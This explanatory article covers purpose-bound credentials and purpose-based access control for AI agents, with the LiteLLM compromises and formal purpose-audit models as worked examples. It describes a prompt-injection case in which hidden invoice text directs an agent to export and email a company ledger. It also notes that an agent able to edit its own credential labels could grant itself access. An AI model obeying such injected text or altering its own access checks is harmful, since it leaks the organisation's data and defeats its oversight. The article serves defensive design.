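# Purpose-bound credentials: recording and checking why an AI agent wants to use a secret

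## What a credential says and what it leaves out

A purpose-bound credential is a password, key or access token that its holder issues or releases with a record of the task it serves, the context of the request and the limits on its use. The record lets the holder check the reason before granting access and lets an auditor check it again later. The idea comes from access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what to which data. It has become more important with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take a goal in plain language, work out the steps and call other software to carry them out. Many of those calls need a credential, and ordinary credentials don't record what the call is for.

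### One agent and one ledger

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its accounting system and asks it to reconcile one quarter's invoices by matching them against payments and posting adjustments where the two disagree. Each adjustment must be under $500.

When the agent connects, the accounting system must establish who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two because an agent can prove its identity and still lack the authority for a particular request.

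The crudest credential is a secret, meaning a value such as a password or an API key (a long string that a program sends with its requests) that gives access to whoever has it. The accounting system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief with a copy of the key. This arrangement is still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat each agent as an identity of its own.

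A token is a better credential because it lasts for a limited time and carries a stated set of permissions. Tokens are usually issued under OAuth 2.0, the standard apps use to request access to data such as your calendar. In OAuth, the permissions are called scopes, and each scope is a label for a class of actions. For example, the agent's token might have one scope for reading the ledger and another for writing to it, and expire after an hour.

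The agent could also use the token to request every entry since the company opened and save the result to a file. The token is genuine and unexpired, and its reading scope covers the request, so the accounting system would return the whole ledger. The writing scope would likewise let the agent post a $40,000 adjustment. The token contains nothing that distinguishes these requests from the ones the company wanted.

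Part of this gap exists only because scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't encode the task's purpose, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, a limit on the number of calls, or an expiry when the task is done. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a token carry structured details of a transaction. An accounting system that supported it could enforce both the quarter and the $500 ceiling without any information about why the agent wanted access.

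Tighter permissions leave less room for misuse, but they cannot distinguish between purposes that produce the same requests. An agent reading the quarter's invoices to reconcile them can make exactly the same requests as one reading them to find out what a rival supplier charges. Misuse can also stay within a limit on each transaction: eighty adjustments of $499, all in favour of one account, move almost $40,000 without any one of them exceeding the ceiling. Surapani and colleagues count limiting such cumulative totals among the main unsolved problems in the field.

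### Valid authority, wrong end

This kind of misuse can happen without theft. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the classic account, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

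According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who had started it and its own licence to write in the directory, and could not keep them apart. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it "had no way of expressing these intents!"

Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by naming the authority it was using for each file. A request to open the billing file with the user's authority would then fail, as it should. This was an early form of stating a reason and having it checked, but the reason covered only whose authority the compiler was using, not what it was using it for. The call also proved too limited, because some applications soon needed more than two hats, and permissions over things other than files had their own mechanisms.

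Hardy preferred a different repair, the capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user hands the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler has nothing left to declare. In the invoice case, the company would give the agent references to only that quarter's invoices, and the agent could not export the whole ledger, whatever reason anyone gave. This is a serious challenge to purpose records. Anyone who proposes them has to show that they do something that granting less access does not, either by addressing misuse within the permitted set or by helping an investigator establish what happened afterwards.

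Prompt injection is the newer version of the problem, in which text that an agent reads steers it towards something its user did not ask for. A supplier's invoice might include, in small grey type, an instruction to export the ledger and email it to an outside address for verification. The model receives both the company's request and the invoice as text, and it may act on either. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a way around authorization, a confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. The hostile text may also arrive through the accounting system, the same system the token protects.

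In Hardy's compiler, the code for writing debugging output did just what its programmers intended, and the fault lay in the permissions around it. In a prompt-injected agent, an attacker has changed what the agent is doing. This difference matters for everything built on stated reasons, because the attacker may also have supplied the reason the agent gives to the accounting system.

### The LiteLLM compromises

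A confused agent misuses whatever authority it has at the time. Long-lived secrets stored together make a much larger target, as two incidents at one company showed in 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source library and proxy server that routes requests to many AI model providers, so one installation may hold keys for dozens of them.

On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. They used a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process ran. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and sent them to a remote server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists its targets as environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and advises users to treat every credential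 on an affected machine as compromised.

LiteLLM reports that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable because, at the package's average rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would yield only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation had fetched a bad version.

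The breach at Mercor is well documented. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that the company had confirmed a major breach through the LiteLLM attack. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) dates the access to March 24–30 and confirms that the intruder downloaded personal data. The access outlasted the malicious packages by days, as one would expect if stolen credentials stayed valid, though the notice does not describe the mechanism. Totals for the whole campaign are less certain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes its figure from the security firm CloudSEK, which also counted over 430,000 build pipelines and cautioned that both figures are reconstructions of exposure that need independent verification.

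A recorded purpose would not have prevented the theft. The malware read secrets already stored on the machine and made no request to whoever had issued them, so nobody could have asked it for a reason. Keeping the secrets elsewhere, or replacing them with tokens that expire within minutes, would have left the thief with fewer usable secrets, but neither measure requires recording a purpose. (PyPI recommends short-lived publishing tokens because a thief can use a long-lived one much later, even if nobody has noticed the original break-in.) A record might have helped investigators afterwards. If every legitimate use of a cloud key has a task behind it, a use without one gives them a lead. However, malware on a machine where an agent is running could file requests in the agent's name and make up the reasons.

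The second compromise, in October, is closer to the invoice example. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to an experimental internal platform where agents opened pull requests (proposals to change code). For that modest job, LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token from the organization owner's account without narrowing its permissions. In May, someone had committed the platform's master key to a public repository. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to extract the token, which gave them an owner's control over every repository the company kept on GitHub.

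The attacker next stole tokens belonging to two engineers. LiteLLM had just relaxed its rules to let any two engineers trigger and approve a release, so the attacker used one stolen token to trigger a release and another to approve it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads.

Anyone at LiteLLM could have stated the purpose of that first token, but the token neither recorded nor enforced it. A narrower token would have denied the attacker the owner's power to switch off the protections on the release repository. It might not have protected the engineers' tokens. The attacker obtained those by committing code to branches so that automated workflows would run it, and an agent that opens pull requests typically needs to commit to branches too. Auditors also have reason to be wary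 of approvals, since two stolen tokens were enough to produce a release with two apparently proper sign-offs.

### What a purpose record would contain

Under this proposal, a request for a credential should include a purpose, a context and a set of constraints. The holder of the secret should check these before releasing anything, and the record should be kept for audit where the requester can't reach it. The holder may be a credential broker, a service that keeps secrets and either uses them on an agent's behalf or gives it short-lived tokens. For the invoice task, the request might look like this.

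| Part of the request | Invoice task | What the holder can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reconcile one quarter's invoices | Whether the ledger's owner permits this use. The agent's sincerity is beyond any direct check. |
| Context | Which agent, for which employee, under which task, at what time | Signatures, the task system, the clock |
| Constraints | That quarter only; adjustments under $500; one hour | Whether they fit the task. The accounting system must then enforce them on each call. |

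A recorded purpose can be used to decide access, limit access or support later review, and a false purpose does different damage in each case. If it is the basis for granting access, the secret's holder releases the token for reconciliation, which is a permitted use, and would refuse it for market research. An attacker then gets in by writing "reconciliation". If it is used to limit access, the holder turns the purpose into constraints, and the same attacker gets one quarter's invoices and small adjustments rather than the whole ledger. If it is used only for review, it blocks nothing, but an auditor who finds an export of the whole ledger filed under a reconciliation task has a contradiction to investigate. An ordinary log would show only a valid token making a permitted read.

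Purpose-based access control, which matches a request's declared purpose against the uses an owner permits, is older than AI agents. An influential early version for agents, proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025), adds a delegation token to OAuth 2.0 and its identity layer, OpenID Connect. The user signs this token, which refers to one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent, so that a service can trace the agent back to a person. The delegation token should also include when it expires or how to revoke it, and it may include an address for audit logs and "the summarized goal of the agent". South and colleagues gave the goal only a minor role, saying it could help a service direct the agent to the right part of its system.

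South and colleagues separate task scoping (which actions or workflows an agent may perform) from resource scoping (which data and tools it may touch). They concede that structured rules handle open-ended tasks poorly. Natural language handles such tasks better, but they consider it too imprecise to serve as a policy on its own. They therefore base enforcement on resources. A language model drafts structured rules from the user's words, the user reviews them, and conventional software applies them. For example, "Reconcile the quarter" would become a rule that names the quarter's invoice records, and that rule would still apply if the agent followed an injected instruction.

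*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft that cites the March LiteLLM attack as its motivation, similarly treats the agent's account of who, what and why as "evidence, not authorization". Other designs from 2026 give the purpose a larger role, for instance by tying every token to one approved task, called a mission. In all of these designs, a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. Otsuka and colleagues list this as an open gap called "semantic intent verification".

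## Matching a request's purpose against permitted uses

Purpose-based access control began as a way to enforce companies' privacy promises inside their databases. A typical promise was to use customers' details only for billing and fixing problems with their service. Ordinary access control can't express this because its rules specify who may read a record but not for what purpose.

*Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) proposed labelling data with its permitted uses, so that the database could compare them with the purpose of each query. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) extended the model to XML documents and other nested data, and added a way to check the purpose a user gives. The fullest account is an article by Byun and Li in *The VLDB Journal*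 (online 2006, print 2008), which has the same title as the 2004 paper.

The model compares a query's access purpose, which is what the query is for, with the data's label, which lists the purposes the owner allows and prohibits. All of these purposes come from a fixed vocabulary that the organization draws up in advance, so the comparison needs no judgement about wording.

### The purpose tree and the rule

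Byun and Li arrange purposes in a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. In their example, which suits a company that sells to the public, the prefix D marks the company's own direct marketing and T marks marketing by third parties.

- General-Purpose
  - Admin
    - Profiling
    - Analysis
  - Purchase
  - Shipping
  - Marketing
    - Direct
      - D-Email
        - Special-Offers
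        - Service-Updates
      - D-Phone
    - Third-Party
      - T-Email
      - T-Postal

Allowing Admin also allows Profiling and Analysis, which keeps labels short. The separate list of prohibitions suits policies stated as bans. For example, a company might decide never to use data about children under 13 for marketing, to comply with COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy.

Write A for the set of allowed purposes and P for the set of prohibited ones. A↓ contains everything in A and everything below it in the tree. P↕ contains everything in P, everything below it and everything above it. The database grants access only if the access purpose lies in

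A↓ − P↕

which means inside the first set and outside the second. Where the two overlap, the prohibition wins.

Suppose the label on a customer's record allows Admin and Direct but prohibits D-Email.

- A↓ is Admin, Profiling, Analysis, Direct, D-Email, D-Phone, Special-Offers and Service-Updates.
- P↕ is D-Email, Special-Offers, Service-Updates, Direct, Marketing and General-Purpose.
- A↓ − P↕ is therefore Admin, Profiling, Analysis and D-Phone.

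Byun and Li's manuscript prints the answer without D-Phone, apparently by mistake. D-Phone is neither above nor below D-Email in the tree, so the prohibition doesn't reach it. (In 2005, Byun and colleagues also listed D-Postal under Direct, and it would survive for the same reason.)

The result excludes Direct, even though the owner allowed it, because it lies above a prohibited purpose. A user who says only "direct marketing" might be planning to send emails, so under the rule that user has to be more specific and say D-Phone.

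*PuRBAC*, a related model by Masoumzadeh and Joshi, shows what can go wrong without this feature. It attaches conditions to purposes, and more specific purposes carry more conditions. In their example, a sales employee may look up a customer's phone number to report a problem with an order if the customer has consented to contact and the time is between 10 am and 4 pm. The broader purpose of informing the customer requires only consent, so an employee who wants the number in the evening can avoid the time limit by stating that purpose. Their fix is to let the specific purpose inherit the broader one's conditions without letting the employee claim the broader one. Byun and Li's rule prevents the same workaround for prohibitions, since a ban on a specific purpose also blocks every vaguer description of it.

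Byun and Li point out that any label can be rewritten as a plain list of allowed purposes, so the list of prohibitions isn't strictly necessary. This works because if a purpose is still allowed after the prohibitions are subtracted, so is every purpose below it. Suppose a purpose remained but one below it was removed. The prohibition that removed the lower purpose would have to be that purpose itself, or lie above or below it on the same branch. In a tree, that prohibition would also lie on the same branch as the higher purpose, and so would have removed it too. They keep the prohibitions because some policies are naturally bans and because the labels are shorter. "Anything except third-party marketing" takes one allowed purpose and one prohibited one, while a plain list would need Admin, Purchase, Shipping and Direct.

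The argument depends on each purpose having only one parent. In 2004, Byun and colleagues considered letting a single Email purpose sit under both Direct and Third-Party, but then no one could tell from "email" alone whose marketing it was.

A query with no stated purpose counts as General-Purpose, the root of the tree. Since the root is above every other purpose, a single prohibition anywhere in a label blocks the query. A user who leaves the purpose out therefore gets only data whose owner allows every use.

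### Labelling a secret

A credential broker could apply the same rule to the secrets it holds. Suppose the company with the invoice agent keeps the key to its accounting system with a broker. Its purpose tree has Any-Purpose at the root, with Accounting and Purchasing below. Accounting divides into Reconciliation and Audit, and Purchasing divides into Reordering and Price-Research. The company's contracts forbid using one supplier's invoices when bargaining with another, so it labels the key allowed for Accounting and Purchasing and prohibited for Price-Research.

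| Purpose stated | In A↓ | In P↕ | Broker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Yes | No | Release |
| Reordering | Yes | No | Release |
| Price-Research | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Purchasing | Yes | Yes, as it lies above Price-Research | Refuse |
| None (counts as Any-Purpose) | No | Yes | Refuse |

An agent that is refused the key for Purchasing can ask again and give Reordering as its purpose. This helps an honest agent, but an agent refused for Price-Research can do the same, and its second request looks ordinary by itself. The broker therefore needs to log refusals as well as releases.

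The analogy with a database is weaker in two respects. First, a credential can't be labelled as finely as data. Byun and Li allow one label for a whole table or for each column, row or value, depending on who has a choice about the permitted uses. A customer usually permits or forbids use of a whole address, so a table of addresses needs only one label per row, whereas a table of customers' names and incomes may need a label on every value. An API key that opens the whole ledger can carry only one label for everything in it. The company could split the key into a reading token and a writing token and allow Audit only for the first, but the labels can't be finer than the tokens its accounting system supports.

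The database and the broker also differ in when they check purpose. The database checks the purpose of each query and returns only what complies. A broker that hands over a key checks once, and the key then works just as well for price research as for reconciliation. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021) similarly criticizes purpose-based schemes for having covered only data at rest in a database. Even in a database, the rule no longer applies once the data leaves, and Byun and Li say that they don't address information flow. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) states that its records of purpose support a decision about one action and prove nothing about later uses of the data. Limits that persist after release belong to a separate field, usage control. A broker that kept the key and made the calls itself would be closer to the database, because it could check a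 purpose for every call.

The labels need protection in both settings. Byun and Li want only trusted staff, such as privacy officers, to be able to change them, while everyone else can only read them. An agent that could edit the label on a key could permit its own request.

### Three ways to learn the purpose

The rule takes the access purpose as given, so its value depends on where that purpose comes from. Byun and Li describe three sources.

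The simplest way to learn a request's purpose is to ask the user. The paper extends SQL, the standard language for database queries, with a clause for stating the purpose, so a user can add "FOR marketing" to a query for customers' names. It warns that this method "requires complete trust on the users" and that the privacy it provides depends entirely on their trustworthiness.

The organization can instead register each application for a purpose. If a program can only print shipping labels, its queries are for shipping, whatever the person running it says. *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at LinkedIn that assigns a purpose to each service account, the kind of account that automated jobs run under. A job registered for advertising and a job registered for job recommendations can send the same query and get different answers, because LinkedIn's members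 choose separately whether each use may draw on their education and their employer. The system enforces more than 110 policies for over 50 purposes and covers more than 20,000 table accesses a day.

Byun and Li note that registration fails for complex applications that use data for several purposes. A general-purpose assistant is an extreme case. An agent built only to reconcile invoices could have its own account registered for that purpose, which would leave it no opportunity to lie about its purpose. Registration still wouldn't reveal that an injected instruction had taken over the agent, because the agent would be using the same account.

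The last option is to infer the purpose from context. If an employee in the shipping department opens a customer's address in a particular application during business hours, the system can reasonably conclude that the purpose is shipping. Byun and Li expect accurate and efficient inference to be difficult. Inference does not rely on anything the requester says, but someone misusing an account in its usual setting will produce the usual context.

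Byun and Li choose to ask the user for a purpose and then check the answer. The check builds on role-based access control, which many organizations already use to assign permissions to job roles and people to those roles. In Byun and Li's version, a role can also include the right to claim a purpose.

Existing roles often don't fit. In their example, a company wants only the staff who send out service updates to be able to claim Service-Updates. Its e-marketing team has analysts, who can read customer profiles, and writers, who can read email addresses, but neither group matches the people working on updates. Byun and Li therefore add conditions to the role, which can refer to facts about the employee or to the state of the system. The resulting conditional role might be

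E-Marketing, where ServiceType = "Update-Info" and the time is between 9 am and 5 pm

An administrator authorizes this conditional role for Service-Updates. When a user states a purpose, the system looks for an authorization for that purpose or for one above it in the tree, and checks whether the user meets the conditions at that moment. If not, it rejects the query; otherwise, it compares the purpose with the labels on the data.

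This check establishes that the user is entitled to claim the purpose, but not that the claim is true. An employee who sends out service updates could copy addresses at 11 am for a private mailing list, claim Service-Updates and pass both tests. An agent acting on an injected instruction could also pass, since its role hasn't changed. The check would still prevent the invoice agent from claiming Audit unless the company had authorized its role for auditing, and it would prevent anyone from claiming Service-Updates at midnight.

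A stated purpose affects the access decision only if the user's role may claim more than one purpose, and a dishonest user can then choose whichever one gives access to the data. If the role may claim only one, the role already determines the purpose, so stating it adds nothing to the decision, though it may still be worth logging.

*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) adds a different test by comparing an AI agent's stated purpose with its query. The system connects a chat assistant to a company's catalogue of datasets. The agent requests a dataset and declares a purpose, and the system either approves the request automatically or sends it to the dataset's owner. When the agent submits a query, the server first confirms that the user has access. A language model then checks whether the query fits the approved purpose and the dataset's terms of use, and the system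 can block the query even if the user has access.

That could catch an agent that was approved for one analysis and then asks for something unrelated, which a role check would miss. It also relies on a language model's judgement, whereas Byun and Li used a fixed rule. Tonnarelli and colleagues evaluated the system by demonstrating it to 16 data governance experts and surveying them. The experts liked the automated governance, but the survey can't measure how often the model lets a bad query through or blocks a good one.

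### What the check costs

Testing the purpose of every value could make a database very slow, so Byun and Li made the test as fast as they could by giving each purpose one position in a string of bits. If the order for the ledger key is Any-Purpose, Accounting, Purchasing, Reconciliation, Audit, Reordering, Price-Research, then A↓ is 0111111, P↕ is 1010001, and a request for Reconciliation is 0001000. The computer combines the request with each set by a bitwise AND, which leaves a 1 only where both strings have one. The request complies if the result is zero for P↕ and nonzero for A↓.

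When the labels belong to rows or single values, the database adds this test to the query's conditions, so it never returns non-compliant rows. The test has to cover the columns that the query filters on as well as those it displays. Otherwise someone could request, for third-party marketing, the names of all customers earning over $100,000. The list would reveal that each of them earns more than that, even if the labels prohibited using income data for marketing.

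Byun and Li measured how much checking purposes slowed queries on a 2.66 GHz PC with 1 GB of memory, running Oracle's 10g database. They used artificial tables with two numeric and five text columns. Every label permitted every purpose, so each query returned all the rows and any extra time came from the checking and the larger tables. They ran each query ten times and cleared the database's caches before each run.

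| What they varied | Table used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, labels on rows, labels on values | 100,000 rows, 14 purposes | Finer labels took longer. With labels on values, the time also rose with the number of columns read. |
| 5 or 14 purposes in the tree | 100,000 rows | No substantial difference |
| Size of each row | 100,000 rows, labels on values | Labels doubled the size of the table with the smallest rows and slowed its queries the most. |
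| Number of rows | 100,000 to 1 million, labels on values | The relative slowdown grew with the table. |
| Indexes that store the results of the checks in advance | 1 million rows, labels on values | Queries became much faster, with a bitmap index slightly ahead of a B+ tree. |

The timings appear as curves, without exact figures. The scale on the charts comparing label types ends at 20 seconds, and the charts of relative slowdown go up to about three times the duration of the unlabelled query.

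The extra storage is easier to calculate. Each value needs two strings, one for allowed purposes and one for prohibited purposes, with one bit per purpose. With seven columns and 14 purposes, the strings take 196 bits, or about 25 bytes, per row. This doubles the size of a 25-byte row but adds a tenth to a 250-byte row. Byun and Li therefore regard the small-row result as an extreme case, since personal records are usually much larger than their labels.

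They conclude that the model adds very little overhead and scales well. For large tables, this conclusion depends on the indexes. They propose building one for each possible purpose, which would mean at least 50 indexes with a vocabulary the size of LinkedIn's. The timings also leave out the step of modifying queries, because they hadn't yet written the software for it and modified the test queries by hand.

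The problem persists on modern systems. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) gives an example in which enforcing 1,000 detailed policies adds as many as 3,000 conditions to a query. LinkedIn avoids much of the work at query time by translating its policies in advance into about 13,000 filtered views of some 4,000 tables and sending each query to the view for its purpose. Tran and colleagues criticize earlier purpose-based models for filtering out whole rows when hiding part of a value would be enough, and for requiring changes to the stored data whenever purposes change.

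For secrets, the amount of computation hardly matters, because the broker makes one comparison per release rather than a million per query. Maintaining the vocabulary is a bigger concern. Byun and Li say that changing the purpose tree can take a lot of work under their encoding, which they accept because they expect changes to be very rare. They suggest leaving spare places in the tree for additions. A company that keeps finding new work for its agents would use those up sooner than one whose privacy policy changes every few years.

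### Earlier and broader models

Byun and Li started from the Hippocratic database, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2002. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) credits it with making purpose a basic element of a database system. As Byun and Li describe it, the design keeps two tables of rules. One lists, for each column of data, the purposes it may serve, the outside parties who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. The other lists the purposes that each user may claim. Byun and Li added the tree, the explicit prohibitions and the option of attaching several purposes to one piece of data. However, their model leaves out the limits on recipients and retention. Both would be useful on a credential, as a ban on passing it on and an expiry time.

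Companies can write their privacy rules in IBM's Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language (EPAL). Each rule allows or denies an action on a category of data, by a category of user, for a purpose and under stated conditions. It can also impose obligations, things the system must do in connection with the access. A rule for the ledger key might release it to invoice agents for reconciliation once the quarter has closed, and oblige the broker to revoke it when the task ends. Byun and Li object that EPAL doesn't connect its categories to the data actually stored in a database, and doesn't address how to enforce the rules efficiently. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) later extended the purpose model by adding a class of purposes that users may pursue only under certain conditions, such as posting adjustments to the ledger provided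 that each is under $500.

*XACML v3.0 Privacy Policy Profile Version 1.0* (2015), from the standards body OASIS, defines two purpose attributes for XACML, OASIS's language for access policies. One holds the purpose for collecting a resource, and the other holds the purpose of the requested action. A sample rule denies access unless the action's purpose matches the resource's purpose, which the rule treats as a text pattern. The rule has no counterpart to P↕, so the company could prohibit using the ledger key for price research only by writing a pattern that excludes that purpose.

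Legg (2012), in *Broken Rule in Privacy Policy Profile*, reported that the published sample rule couldn't work because it passed whole lists of purposes to a function that accepts only single values. OASIS corrected this in a January 2014 draft. Jafari (2014), in *Comments on XACML Privacy Policy v1.0 profile*, pointed out that the profile covered only one kind of policy, a list of allowed purposes attached to a resource. He wanted it to include prohibitions and policies that start from the action, the person or the surroundings, such as a rule that the sales department's computers may never serve product research. He also suggested making the standard rules optional. In October 2014, OASIS made its one rule a non-binding example but didn't add the other kinds of policy. A product can now conform to the profile by using either of the two attributes, without comparing them.

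XACML itself can still express Jafari's other policies, because it is a language for attribute-based access control. In this approach, a policy decision point (the component that decides whether a request is allowed) can use any available facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the surroundings. Purpose is one attribute among many, so a policy could require a permitted purpose, a particular agent, an open task and a weekday. Byun and Li's conditional roles do some of this by combining a role with facts about the employee and the time. The approach is still under development. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from February, restates XACML's model so that it no longer depends on XML.

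More attributes help when the policy decision point can check them without relying on the agent, as it can with the time or the state of a task. The privacy profile doesn't specify where the purpose of the action should come from, so the purpose may be only what the agent claims.

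## When an action counts as serving a purpose

Byun and Li's rule compares a label on the data with a label on the request, so it works only if the request is labeled correctly. Suppose the invoice agent asks for the key to the payroll system and gives reconciliation as its reason. To judge that request, the company has to know what would make asking for a payroll key part of reconciling invoices.

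In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz, Datta and Wing propose that an action is for a purpose if whoever takes it chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They object that earlier methods, including Byun and Li's, start from actions already labelled and leave the labelling to intuition. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), they refined the method and tested the definition with a survey.

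### The physician's X-ray

Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice with a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. He takes a patient's X-ray and sends the medical record to his practice for analysis. HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, allows this if it is for treatment. The physician says he needed a diagnosis, but the referral also brings his practice money, so the hospital's auditor investigates.

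Whether the doctor sent the record to get a diagnosis depends on the circumstances. If he sent it before taking the X-ray, he can't have been seeking a diagnosis, because his practice can only analyse X-rays. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, he could have reached the same diagnosis without the referral. Tschantz and colleagues call such an action redundant, and a redundant action doesn't count as being for the purpose.

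The redundancy test removes one action and leaves the rest of what the physician did unchanged. Suppose he can reach a diagnosis either by sending the record to a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan. If he sends the record and orders no scan, removing the referral leaves him without a diagnosis, so the referral counts. Asking whether the referral was necessary would be simpler, but that test is too strict. Neither action is necessary because the other would do, so a necessity test would conclude that whichever he chose wasn't for diagnosis.

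Purposes can also be met to different degrees, so a second opinion that improves the diagnosis isn't redundant, even if the physician could have made a diagnosis alone. An action can also serve a purpose when the plan fails. A test that finds nothing was still for diagnosis if it had some chance of success and was part of the best available plan. A helpful action doesn't qualify if a better one was available.

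### The formal model

Tschantz and colleagues express this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "X-ray taken, diagnosis unclear";
- a set of actions;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a), which measures how well taking action a in state s serves the purpose;
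- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Only the rewards depend on the purpose, so an auditor who wants to test for profit instead of treatment changes the rewards and keeps the same states, actions and probabilities.

A strategy σ chooses an action for every state. Its value in a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow:

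V(σ, s) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(σ, s′), where a = σ(s)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value in any state.

In the hospital model, the X-ray settles the diagnosis 90% of the time. When it doesn't, the private practice's test succeeds 80% of the time. Only a diagnosis brings a reward, which is 12. If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing immediately is worth 12. Sending the record first delays the reward by one step, which reduces its value to 12γ, or 10.8 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. An optimal strategy for treatment therefore never sends the record when the X-ray is clear.

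Discounting doesn't rule out redundant actions that come after the last reward. Once the physician has made the diagnosis, sending the record delays no reward, so a strategy that includes it is still optimal. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which earns no reward and ends the plan. They discard an optimal strategy if another optimal one takes the same actions but stops earlier in at least one case and never later. They prove that at least one strategy always remains.

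### The invoice agent and the payroll key

The same method can test the agent's request for the payroll key. Suppose that posting a complete reconciliation earns a reward of 10 and posting one with an unexplained payment earns 6. A payroll lookup earns nothing and takes one step. If a payment is unexplained, there is an 80% chance that the agent will find the explanation in payroll, perhaps because the company paid a contractor through payroll. The discount factor is 0.9.

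For each logged action, the auditing algorithm calculates the value of taking that action and then following the best plan. It rules out the purpose if another action would have had a higher value, or if the logged action has a value of zero or less and isn't Stop.

| Situation when the agent asks for the key | Value of asking | Value of the best alternative | Was it for reconciliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
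| Every payment matches | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10, by posting now | No |
| One payment is unexplained | 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) = 8.28 | 6, by posting with the gap | Possibly |
| The agent has already posted the reconciliation | 0 | 0, by stopping | No, the request is redundant |

All three rows have the same agent, key and stated reason, so a check against a purpose tree would give the same result for each. The planning test distinguishes them by what the agent still had left to do.

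### What an auditor can conclude

The entry in the middle row is only "possibly" because an auditor sees the agent's actions but not the planning behind them. An agent following an injected instruction to collect salaries could have made the same request at the same moment.

The physician could also hide a profit motive. Sending the record after an unclear X-ray fits treatment, but it also fits a model in which the only reward is 9 for each referral. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They claim that his entire strategy could be identical for either purpose, but that is too strong under their own definitions, because a physician planning only for profit would also refer patients whose X-rays were clear, and would stop after the referral without diagnosing anyone. Still, the log up to the referral fits both purposes, which is enough for their argument. Auditors also have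 a reason to examine many patients together, since referrals after clear X-rays would reveal the profit motive.

What an auditor can prove depends on how the company wrote the rule.

| Rule | No optimal plan for the named purpose fits the log | Some optimal plan for it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Use the key only for reconciliation | Violation | Inconclusive |
| Don't use the key for market research | Compliance | Inconclusive |

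Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an "only for" rule, because some other purpose will nearly always fit the same actions. They accept this because someone who passes is at least "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is less reassuring for a secret, because an agent that has obtained the payroll key for a plausible lookup may also copy the salaries. The argument holds only if the log covers everything the agent does with the key. If the log is incomplete, the auditor has to consider every sequence of actions that could have produced it, which makes a purpose harder to rule out.

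For prohibitions, Tschantz and colleagues advise auditors to focus on logs that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one. They also see the difficulty as a reason for blunter rules. They noted in 2011 that many hospitals would forbid referrals to a physician's own practice or require a second opinion. The company could similarly have someone in payroll look into unexplained payments, so that the invoice agent never needs the key. On this view, purpose may be more useful for writing such rules than as a direct input to an audit.

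The algorithm can help to write simple rules. In the 2012 paper, Tschantz and colleagues model a regional database of medical records, where a physician can prepare for future patients by reading their records or studying general medical literature. They ran 33 versions of the model. When a given patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being next, reading that patient's record counted as treatment only if it helped about 9,700 times as much as studying. A manager could turn this into a rule against reading a record without a reason to expect the patient. The equivalent rule for the payroll key would be to release it only while the ledger shows an unexplained payment. A credential broker could check that condition without relying on anything the agent says.

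### What people mean by "purpose"

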